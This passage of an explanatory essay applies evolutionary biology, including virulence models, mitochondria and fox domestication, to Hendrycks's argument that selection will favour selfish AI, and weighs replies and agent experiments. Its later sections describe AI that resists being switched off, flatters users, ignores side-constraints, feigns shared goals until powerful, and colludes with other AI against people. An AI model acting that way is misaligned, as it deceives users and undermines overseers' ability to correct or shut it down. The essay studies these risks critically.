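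A related virus, M13, behaved differently. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) found that under their conditions infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones from the start. They then transferred cultures 20 times, with 18 populations in each of four treatments. In three treatments, uninfected bacteria made up none, about 1% or about half of the cells at the start of each transfer. In the fourth, they transferred only the virus, into entirely fresh bacteria. The infected bacteria that grew fastest at the end came from populations in which the virus could both pass to daughter cells and infect new hosts, so horizontal transmission did not simply make the virus more harmful.

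But the same viruses no longer helped the original strain of bacteria. Shapiro and colleagues had let the bacteria evolve too, and the bacteria had apparently adapted to a virus that was getting worse for other bacteria. In the treatment without fresh hosts, the researchers recovered virus from only 3 of the 18 populations. A virus that depends almost entirely on its host's reproduction may become mild, but it may also disappear.

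### How much harm pays

Horizontal transmission does not favour unlimited harm, since a dead host usually stops spreading the infection. The standard model of this balance measures a parasite's fitness by $R_0$, the number of new infections that one infection causes when everyone else is susceptible. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which the parasite kills its hosts, and let $c$ be the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or unrelated deaths. An infection then lasts $1/(c+\alpha)$ on average. Suppose that a parasite which exploits its host more also spreads faster, but with diminishing returns, at a rate $b\sqrt{\alpha}$. Then

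$$R_0 = \frac{b\sqrt{\alpha}}{c+\alpha}.$$

To find the maximum, take the logarithm, differentiate and set the result to zero:

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha} = \frac{1}{c+\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = c.$$

A parasite causes the most new infections when the harm it does doubles the rate at which infections end. If infections would otherwise last ten days on average, $c$ is 0.1 per day, the most successful parasite also has $\alpha = 0.1$, and infections last five days on average. Half of them end because the parasite kills the host. A parasite that did a quarter as much harm, or four times as much, would cause 20% fewer new infections.

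The most successful level of harm does not depend on the constant $b$. Making all transmission harder, for example through better hygiene, therefore reduces the number of infections without changing that level. Raising $c$ increases that level, because a parasite that will soon lose its host anyway gains less from sparing it.

The result also depends on transmission having diminishing returns as harm increases. If the transmission rate were $b\alpha$, $R_0$ would be $b\alpha/(c+\alpha)$, which keeps rising with $\alpha$, so selection would always favor more harm. Ebert and Bull (2003) note in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence* that researchers have rarely mentioned this condition or supported it with data.

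A similar calculation covers parasites that use both routes. Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, assume that vertical transmission needs no harm at all. If infected hosts produce infected offspring at a rate $g$, their condition for the parasite's best level of harm becomes, with the square root used above,

$$\alpha = c - g.$$

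With $c = 0.1$ and $g = 0.04$, the best level of harm for the parasite falls from 0.1 to 0.06. Once $g$ reaches $c$, the parasite does best by causing no harm. As in the 1991 experiment, the parasite benefits more from the host's survival when more of its copies come through the host's offspring.

But hosts evolve too. If they evolve to clear infections faster, $c$ rises and selection again favors more harmful parasites. Shillcock and colleagues compared the case where every offspring of an infected host inherits the infection with the case where none does. Where full vertical transmission led to a stable balance between parasite and host, the parasites were more harmful than they would have been without any vertical transmission. Under other conditions, such as when clearing an infection greatly reduced the host's fitness, hosts evolved weaker defenses, parasites evolved to do less harm,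 and the infection became nearly harmless.

The most damaging criticism of the trade-off model comes from Ebert and Bull, and Bull himself worked on the virus experiments. They regard designs that compare purely vertical with heavy horizontal transmission as extreme, and doubt that the trade-off is strong enough to change real diseases quickly. For many pathogens, killing the host may barely affect transmission. HIV seems to spread mostly in the months after infection, years before an untreated patient dies. The model also treats harm as a consequence of transmission, so it explains little about harm that doesn't help a pathogen spread. Polio paralyses people when it gets into the nervous system, but the virus multiplies in the gut, and more than 99% of infections cause no symptoms.

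Ebert and Bull think it works better to act on the harm directly, and their main example is diphtheria. The diphtheria bacterium has a harmless form and a form that makes a toxin, which inflames the throat and presumably helps the bacterium spread. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin but not to the bacterium, so the toxin no longer brings any advantage in vaccinated people. The toxic form became rarer after mass vaccination, and more common again when vaccination lapsed in the former Soviet Union. Changing how much a harmful feature benefits the replicator seems more dependable than changing how often the replicator moves between carriers and hoping that this reduces the harm.

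Vertical transmission can also fail to produce a helpful partner when a replicator becomes indispensable without being useful. The textbook Frozen Evolution calls this a "drug-dealer strategy" and gives the example of certain genetic elements in bacteria, which make one enzyme that cuts DNA and another that protects the cell's own DNA from being cut. If a cell loses the element, the protection wears off first, and the remaining cutting enzyme kills the cell. Bacteria that keep the element do better than those that lose it, but only because losing it is fatal. Anyone who compared the two groups without knowing this would conclude that the element was good for bacteria.

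### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Some replicators that used to live apart now share almost all their interests. Mitochondria, which supply most animal and plant cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that joined with another microbe, an archaeon, and they now reproduce only inside the resulting cells. Biologists call such an event a major evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole.

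The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggested in 2023 that humans and AI could go through such a transition, and he developed the idea with Michael Hochberg in 2025. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises their case that AI already affects whom people meet, what work they get and what they learn, and that people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

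Dependence alone is not enough for this. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) applies Lewontin's conditions to combinations of humans and AI, which means the combination itself would have to reproduce and pass on its features. Today's language models do not meet these conditions. Companies make many copies of a model's weights, but nobody's model descends from the one their parents used. An earlier draft of the paper compares AI with language, which every child acquires and no society could do without. Language has no evolutionary interests separate from those of its speakers, but an AI lineage might have interests of its own.

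Rainey describes two ways the conditions could be met. AI systems might reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form lasting partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Alternatively, children might inherit AI. His example is a society whose institutions give each child an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. If those systems kept what they had learned from the parents, each family and its AI would resemble the family and AI of earlier generations, and selection could act on the two together.

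Under the formula at the start of this section, an AI's success would depend on its family's only if nearly all its copies went to that family's children, so that $h$ stayed close to zero. The AI would also need to have no influence over which systems the children received, or it could raise $s$ as the t haplotype does. A commercial AI company, by contrast, supplies the same model to millions of unrelated people and often replaces it within a year or two, while a human generation takes nearly thirty years. If a family's AI passed to two children in that time, but some feature of it also got it copied into 100 unrelated households, selection would act almost entirely on that feature, much as it does on the features that help an airborne virus spread.

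Businesses might be better candidates, because a new firm can form in less time than a child takes to grow up. Rainey points out that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of training staff, someone could copy it to a new place and recruit new people around it, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Competition could then favour the combinations of firm and AI that produced the most offshoots like themselves. This would tie the AI's success to the firm's, but not to its workers'. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how far they complied with the AI's routines.

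He calls the whole analysis speculative and raises several difficulties with it. AI lineages that reproduced independently might evolve interests that conflict with those of humans, and the partnership would then need policing, sanctions or choice of partner, as biological partnerships do. It is also unclear what counts as reproduction when people design part of each new generation. The comparison with genomes suggests a further problem, because suppressors evolve in a genome when thousands of other genes are harmed by one that cheats, and a partnership between a person and an AI has no such majority. People might do the policing by controlling which systems get copied, but the merger would then add little to that control.

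AI's human origin is no safeguard either. Rainey's biological precedent is transmissible cancer. Ordinary tumours die with the animal they grew in, but a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and a venereal tumour of dogs spread from one animal to another as living cells, and have become separate lineages that evolve independently. Each began as part of an animal's body, but once $h$ was no longer zero, that origin did not stop it from becoming a parasite on others of the same species.

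If a merger did take place, selection would favour whatever increased the number of combined individuals, and either partner could end up worse off than before. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus, which comes mainly from the other partner, controls them. Yet they are among the most abundant things descended from any bacterium, so by number of copies they have done extremely well. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory ensures that the lineage which starts a transition will end up controlling it. Humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg, in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions also reduced the autonomy of the parts and led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true, but it concerns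 how long the forms last, and people may reasonably care more about what it would be like to live as part of one.

Even if AI systems passed only from parents to children, natural selection would favor systems that increased the number of descendants their users left. People don't always want more descendants, as their use of contraception shows. A system would leave more copies if it persuaded its users to have larger families, whether or not this made them happier.

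## The argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI

AI systems spread through competition between companies and between governments, not through families. Hendrycks argues that this competition will multiply the AI systems best at spreading and keeping power, and that people could lose control of their future as a result.

Others had made parts of this argument before. In his 1863 essay, Butler also expected machines to "treat us kindly" for as long as they depended on people. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), Farmer and Belin warned in 1991 that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control, and urged people to shape its evolution early. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a documentary interview that unless people program advanced AI correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their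 own survival first.

### Premises and conclusion

Hendrycks sets the argument out in roughly this form:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks's conclusion is about the most influential systems, so it is compatible with some developers building unselfish ones. He expects other developers to build less scrupulous systems that outcompete the unselfish ones.

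"May" in the second line is weaker than "probably" in the third. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that selection will dominate, and a 60% chance of selfish AI if it does, this argument supports only a 36% chance of selfish AI. Hendrycks's lecture slides avoid this problem by stating that natural selection "will dominate", which is a much bolder claim.

The premise about selfishness can't be a general law either. In Hendrycks's list of ten kinds of things that evolve, the legal systems that survive tend to be fairer and more efficient, and the successful scientific theories tend to be more accurate. Selection has made these things better for people because people kept the ones that served them. He therefore needs a narrower premise, that selection favours selfishness in AI development in particular, and most of his paper defends that.

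### How AI meets Lewontin's conditions

To establish variation, Hendrycks argues that there will be many AI systems and that they will differ. An army and an advertising agency want different things from AI, and each will adapt a general model to its needs. Groups of varied systems also tend to make better decisions than a single system, and one weakness is less likely to make them all fail. These are good reasons to expect variety in skills, but the argument requires variety in selfishness, and customers who want different skills may all want honesty. For variety in selfishness, he relies on careless customers, such as a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law".

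His condition for inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. This can happen without literal reproduction. Developers can copy or modify a model, and one AI system can learn by imitating another. Even when engineers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

Hendrycks says that any retention above zero is enough for natural selection to apply. That is true, but weak inheritance can lose most of each generation's gain, as it did with the creatures whose size was only loosely inherited. Copying a weight file preserves all of a model's traits, while a competitor that imitates a successful product may reproduce very few of them.

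As evidence that fitness differs, he points out that people adopt some systems more than others. In his example, users moved from Internet Explorer to faster and more reliable browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually rebuilt its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

Since these conditions are so easy to meet, Hendrycks concludes that the only open question is how intense selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems are numerous, varied and quick to change, and if companies and countries compete hard. He imagines millions or billions of AI generations within one human lifetime. But how long a generation lasts depends on what people or programs are copying. Rewriting an agent's instructions takes seconds, while training a large model takes months.

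But the direction of selection is also uncertain. Stronger selection makes AI more helpful if systems that benefit humans more tend to be copied more, and less helpful if they tend to be copied less.

### The traits Hendrycks expects to spread

Hendrycks does expect usefulness to help a system spread. His worry is that several other traits will help too.

People can only reward work they believe is good. When an AI system knows more than its users, it may be rewarded more for telling them what they expect to hear, or for leaving out something important but inconvenient.

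**Being hard to switch off.** Suppose two systems are equally useful, but one is tightly built into companies' daily operations and the other is easy to remove. If companies drop 5% of the copies of the entrenched system each month and 10% of the other's, then after a year 54% of the entrenched copies and 28% of the others are still running. If the two systems started in equal numbers, the entrenched one now makes up about two thirds of the total, without needing to resist being switched off. Hendrycks adds that a system could argue that an off-switch makes it less reliable, or encourage its users to depend on it emotionally.

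**Gaining resources and influence.** A system with more money, computing power or access can do more for its owner, so the owner has a reason to provide them. Those resources also let the system promote its own wider use.

**Having weak side-constraints.** A side-constraint is a limit on how an agent may pursue its goal, such as "don't lie". An agent that is willing to break the law has every option that a law-abiding agent has, plus illegal ones that will sometimes be profitable. How much an agent loses in practice by keeping to such constraints depends on how often people catch and punish offenders.

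Each mechanism is plausible, but none shows that the trait it favours will prevail over opposing pressures. Internet Explorer was entrenched, since some websites required it and, as Hendrycks notes, Microsoft prevented users from removing it, yet better browsers replaced it. He also accepts that seeking power and preserving oneself can reduce fitness. An agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that uses them to make other agents like itself.

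### Selfish behaviour without selfish intent

A system can have these traits without wanting anything for itself. Hendrycks compares AI to the liver fluke, which makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke gets into its next host this way without planning to.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind with language models. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded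 copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other market ignored errors but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents there initially wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so an average agent lost 209 units a round and would be bankrupt by the fifth round.

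Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market that fined agents for errors and fell to 10% in the market that charged them for tokens. Working through a problem step by step uses tokens, so the agents that survived in the second market had prompts that discouraged it, such as "You are a silent calculator". In a control condition, the experimenters removed agents at random and accuracy ended at 67%, so the rewording of prompts cannot explain the fall to 10%.

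The agents received no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they could not have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes. The experiment supports his claim that selection can produce bad behaviour nobody intended, but not the idea that selection tends to favour bad behaviour, since the same process produced very accurate agents when errors cost money.

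Leaving intent out also makes "selfish" very broad. Hendrycks applies it to an AI that pretends to share people's goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own, one so charming that people would protest at its removal, one that helps engineers build models that are harder to interpret, and one that automates a task and leaves people jobless. Only the first is clearly selfish in the ordinary sense. The AI that automates a task may just be a good product with a bad side effect, like the power loom, and evidence that selection favours such products is not evidence that it will produce deceptive AI.

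Hendrycks does expect some AI systems to become deliberately selfish eventually. He argues that if systems could edit their own values, those that came to value their own fitness above everything else, which he calls fitness maximisers, would outcompete the others. This is a separate and stronger prediction, and it requires both that systems can edit their values and that competition is so close that those that care about anything else don't survive.

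### Reciprocity

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry members of their group, and people help strangers. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations for this cooperation and argues that the mechanisms they describe will not protect people from AI.

In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another who is likely to return the favour. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns a good reputation, which attracts help from others. Both work only while the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks advanced AI systems will have no more reason to cooperate with people than people have to cooperate with ravens. Hendrycks's slides extend the point to trade.

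Economists' standard reply is the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its time and computing power are limited, so it can gain by trading with people and leaving them the tasks where its lead is smallest. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people earn enough to live on, and it assumes that the AI can't simply take what they own.

Lo and Zhao examine reciprocity with a formal model in which people decide which AI systems to restore after a failure. Copies of one AI model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. Helping people can then work like insurance for an AI system, because it gives them a reason to restore it.

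A simplified version shows how. Suppose a line of AI systems devotes a share $f$ of its copies to helping people. In nine periods out of ten, each helpful copy leaves one copy and each unhelpful copy leaves two, because it spends everything on its own replication. In the remaining period, a shared fault shuts them all down, and people restart only the helpful ones. Growth compounds from period to period, so the line that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

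$$g(f) = 0.9\ln(2-f) + 0.1\ln f.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.1/f = 0.9/(2-f)$, so $f = 0.2$. Selection therefore favours the line that devotes a fifth of its copies to helping over one that never helps, which dies out at the first fault, and one that always helps, which never grows.

Now suppose that a fraction $e$ of the unhelpful copies also come back after a fault. The last term becomes $0.1\ln(f + e(1-f))$, and some helpfulness still pays only if

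$$\frac{0.1(1-e)}{e} > \frac{0.9}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e < \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%.$$

Above 18%, selection favours no helpfulness at all. In this version, it makes no difference whether the copies come back because people mistook them for helpful ones or because they can restart themselves.

This partly supports Hendrycks, because the incentive to help people disappears once AI can recover without them. It also corrects both him and Butler about the period before that, when dependence on people is not enough to make AI helpful. People have to direct their support to the systems that help them, and Lo and Zhao point out that this takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little of it for people to survive. In the example, four fifths of the copies do nothing for people.

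### Kinship and group selection

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this as a rule: selection favours helping if

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is their relatedness. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but draws the right conclusion. People do not carry an AI system's weights, so $r$ is zero and kinship gives the system no reason to help them.

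Hendrycks also predicts that kinship will make AI systems favour one another over people. This is doubtful as a general claim. He treats relatedness as overall similarity, and remarks that people are more closely related to cows than to AI. In Hamilton's rule, however, $r$ measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same inherited feature as the actor. Copies of one model are related in this sense, but models from two rival companies may not be related at all, even if they are more like each other than like a human. Kin selection therefore predicts loyalty among copies of the same model, but not solidarity among AI systems in general.

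There is also a substitute for kinship. Suppose that helping people costs an AI system $c$ copies, and that people give $b$ extra copies to each system they judge to be helpful. They correctly recognise a helpful system with probability $p$, and mistake an unhelpful one for helpful with probability $q$. Helping pays if $pb - c > qb$, or

$$(p-q)\,b > c.$$

The accuracy of people's judgement now takes the place of relatedness. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, helping is advantageous if people are right 70% of the time about both kinds of system ($0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$), but not if they are right 55% of the time ($0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$). Lo and Zhao derive a similar condition and note its resemblance to Hamilton's rule.

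Group selection is the idea that groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, even if cooperation is costly for each member. Hendrycks replies that this produces kindness within groups and viciousness between them, as in chimpanzees, and that AI systems will do better in groups without people. The last claim assumes that people contribute nothing the group needs. At present, people own the computers and pay for the electricity, and the law recognises their contracts and property. A group of AI systems without people would have to obtain all of this some other way. Hendrycks could be right about a later period, but the argument then assumes that AI has already become independent of people, and group selection does not explain how that would happen.

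### Moral reasoning

Some people hope that more intelligent AI will also be more moral. Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AI acts on them, and AI will act on them. If each of these assumptions independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34%.

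He doubts the assumption that the moral truth would benefit people most. An AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie to people but do nothing for their welfare. An AI that reasoned about a fair social contract might leave people out of it, as people usually leave out cows.

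This is a good argument against relying on moral progress, but it does not show that morality will have no effect. It also concerns AI that works out its morals alone. Developers can train a model to behave decently without settling which moral theory is true, much as parents do with children. Hendrycks includes something similar among his remedies. The evolutionary question is then whether decent systems are copied as often as others.

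### Cooperation among language-model agents

Researchers began to test how cooperation evolves among language models soon after Hendrycks wrote. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player can give some of its resources to another, who receives twice the amount given. All players end up with more if everyone is generous, but each does better by keeping its resources. No two agents meet twice, so an agent benefits from being generous only through its reputation. Donors see some of what the recipient and its earlier partners did.

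Each generation had 12 agents. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation increased in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose and then fell sharply. Small differences at the start seemed to matter. The three Claude runs in which cooperation increased began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%.

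Selection may not have caused all of this. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, that difference belongs to the term for imperfect copying. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their control condition to deal with the same problem.

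Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four newer models to write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He then simulated populations of 12 agents, in which higher-scoring strategies were more likely to be copied, until one attitude had taken over. When the three attitudes started out equally common and every move was carried out as intended, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style. Neutral strategies, which also cooperated most of the time, won most often for the other two.

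Aggressive strategies did far better when they made up 8 of the 12 agents at the start and a tenth of all moves flipped at random. They took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. By chance they would have taken over in 67% of runs, because they started with two thirds of the population. Only three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt exceeded that figure, all with Google's Gemini models. In these conditions selection mostly failed to remove aggression, but it seldom favoured it by much.

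Larger groups may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar cites work by Willis and colleagues in which newer models led to worse outcomes for groups of hundreds of agents, but does not settle why the results disagree.

Even the most cooperative results do not show that AI will cooperate with people, because no people took part in these games. Agents that learn to trust one another could also fix prices together, and Vallinder and Hughes warn about such collusion. Hendrycks expects AI systems to develop reciprocity among themselves and leave people out, so cooperation among agents is consistent with his argument. A test of his claim would need to include people, or at least players with as little to offer the agents as he expects people to have.

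### Cowen's request for a model

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from a verbal argument. Cowen asked for a formal model of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics.

One was that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so they may not choose ruthless AI. The other was that people can use contracts. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can get good work from an agent whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent does not mind risk, a contract can let it keep whatever its work earns above a fixed fee, which gives it a strong incentive to work well. An agent that dislikes risk will accept less of it and work less hard, but will usually still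 do a fair amount of work. If AI systems did no useful work, people would stop investing in them.

Cowen's point about copying is the stronger one, because it concerns the sign of the covariance, which Hendrycks's general premises don't determine. It isn't decisive, since what pleases people can differ from what is good for them. Contracts work only on an agent that values what the contract offers, and only if someone can observe the results and enforce the terms. But they can be effective among AI agents. *CoopEval* (2026) tested mixed groups of language models in social dilemmas. A reputation mechanism raised collective welfare from 7% to 23% of the way to the best possible outcome, while contracts raised it to 80%.

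Formal models have since reached different conclusions because they make different assumptions. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can reward helpful systems, and selection can favour helpfulness under certain conditions. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), giving output to people slows an AI population's growth without helping it reproduce, so selection works against it. The same paper describes a 2024 model by Ely and Szentes in which people stay in charge, but AI systems that promote themselves are hard to police because prices may not reflect what each system contributes. Harris's model, in which people allocate computing power, also belongs to this group. None of these models shows that selfish AI is the normal result of selection, but they do show what would make it likely, above all an ability to replicate without human support.

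Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that it would be wrong to wait for such questions to be settled. They cite Hendrycks in support of their own warning about AI that evolves, and appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. This is a fair reply to anyone who would do nothing until different models give the same result. But the principle does not identify which measures would work, and that depends heavily on which assumptions are true.

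### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes remedies at several levels and expects each to be imperfect. Some are meant to undermine the premise that selection produces selfish behaviour, by changing how AI systems behave or which behaviour gives them an advantage. Others are meant to keep natural selection from dominating, which is another premise of the argument.

Better training objectives aim to stop selfish behaviour at its source. He suggests, for example, that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote on what it should do. Whatever the objective, a system may behave well during training and differently afterwards, so he also proposes internal constraints, such as an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, and tools that inspect a model's workings for signs of deception. These have the same aim, but a rival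 company can leave them out if they make its product less competitive.

Regulation and international agreements would weaken the competition, making the premise that selection will dominate less likely to hold. Following his advice not to give AI systems rights for the next several decades would have the same effect, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems continue to exist.

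His most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people that would act together against any system that tried to seize power. Early human groups seem to have restrained would-be tyrants in a similar way. If the coalition worked, selfishness would no longer be an advantage, even in a competitive world. But it would depend on AI systems siding with people against other AI systems, and Hendrycks argues elsewhere in the paper that selection will make them side with one another. He recognises the danger of collusion and suggests making the systems depend on human wellbeing to function, though he thinks they may eventually evolve a way around this too.

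## The reply that AI is domesticated

Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, differences in fitness and inheritance. Yet most dogs are gentle with people, so we cannot predict from these conditions alone whether an evolving population will become selfish. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point. They accept that AI development meets the conditions, but think AI systems currently evolve the way dogs do.

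Biologists usually judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Dogs are domesticated as long as people choose which ones breed, and they go feral when they escape that control. House cats are an intermediate case, since most roam and choose their own mates. So far, AI models are clearly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff built it and decided to release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and spawned it.

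### Minimal and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that it applies to AI by using Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But his argument that it produces selfishness draws on wild animals, where selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the parents with an aim in mind. An urge to stay alive and gather resources gives wild animals more descendants in almost all circumstances, with a few well-understood exceptions such as insects that die defending their hive. A dog breeder, by contrast, may kill a dog that attacks people, or at least not breed from it, so selection makes dogs meeker.

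Hendrycks mentions the distinction in an appendix but ignores it because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about the theory, but his conclusion depends on whether AI development is more like life in the wild or breeding by humans. Selfishness can help an animal have more offspring in the wild but leave it with fewer when humans choose which animals breed.

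This is a sound objection to inferring selfishness from natural selection in general. It is weaker against the parts of Hendrycks's paper that describe particular ways people might choose badly, such as keeping a system because it is hard to remove.

Boudry and Friederich describe how blind a process is using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations on several scales. The scales include how faithfully features pass to offspring, how smoothly fitness changes when a feature changes slightly, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. An empire that grows by conquest but never has offspring is a marginal case, and so is a computer virus that spreads but never mutates.

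AI development differs from the standard case of natural selection. Animals and plants change mostly through small random variations, and their cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA copied. Engineers change AI on purpose, often in large leaps. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the fact that intelligent agents direct this process by designing new versions, choosing which versions to keep, or both. They consider the choosing more important, because even random variants survive only if the agents keep them.

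For the same reason, they find it harmless to call a spaniel's genes selfish. Breeders' taste for floppy ears and soft fur already explains why the genes for these traits spread, so it adds nothing to say that the genes use the traits to manipulate breeders into copying them. Boudry and Friederich think the selfish-replicator view is useful mainly when no intentional agent does the selecting.

The word "mainly" matters because a breeder can control which animals mate without controlling which genes they pass on. Suppose a breeder of mice chooses every pair but cannot recognise carriers of the t haplotype. Male carriers will still pass t to most of their pups. The breeder's wishes explain the coat colour of these mice but not the presence of t. Domestication therefore removes the need for a replicator's point of view only for features that the breeder can see and acts on.

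### The Siberian foxes

The best-known experiment on domestication began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after he died, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). They started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers graded them for tameness. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class let people touch them but didn't respond warmly, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined.

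The researchers typically bred from only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding. By the sixth generation they needed a new class, the "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Its share grew as follows:

| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
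|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70% to 80% |

Belyaev's group also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, published by Kathryn Lord and colleagues in 2019, criticised the usual account of the experiment. It traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. The experiment did not start with wild animals, so the table does not show how long it takes to tame one. Some tame foxes also had white patches and floppy ears, which became famous as by-products of selection for tameness, but Lord and colleagues found that some such features were already present in the Canadian foxes.

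The criticism does not undermine the result that Boudry and Friederich's reply needs, which is that friendliness increased when people selected for it. But the experimenters had advantages that AI companies may lack. They tested every animal for exactly the quality they wanted and bred for nothing else. Even so, more than four fifths of the tenth generation fell short of the elite class.

In a summary of the paper, written alone, Boudry notes that domestication can be shallow. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite and cattle still struggle when someone tries to slaughter them, because breeders started with animals that already had an instinct for self-preservation. AI did not descend from wild animals, so there may be less to breed out. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text by people, who have that instinct and often write about it.

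### Why domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich state that "domesticated" describes only who controls reproduction. People bred some pit bulls and rottweilers to be vicious, and the American Bully XL can be a danger even to its owner. If an army developed AI to kill enemy soldiers and kept the most lethal versions, those systems would still be fully domesticated in this sense.

In the same summary, Boudry argues that even hostile countries would select against selfishness. A government may want a weapon that destroys any target it names, but no government wants one that pursues its own aims or turns on the people who made it. This is a good reason to expect armies to select for obedience, but an obedient weapon still harms the people it is used against, and their interests also count towards human benefit.

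Ordinary consumer products raise the same problem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet* (2026), Boudry compares AI that people select for its power to hold attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He argues that the harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution. That is true, but it concedes that human selection can produce harmful products. Smokers chose cigarettes, manufacturers decided which ones to make, and the product still killed people in great numbers. So the domestication reply, if it succeeds, shows that rebellious AI is less likely but leaves open whether AI will be good for people.

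### Markets that nobody steers

A market has no single person choosing the way a breeder chooses from a litter, and competition between companies can lead to results that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich consider this the most serious objection to their reply, and answer it with the history of other dangerous technologies.

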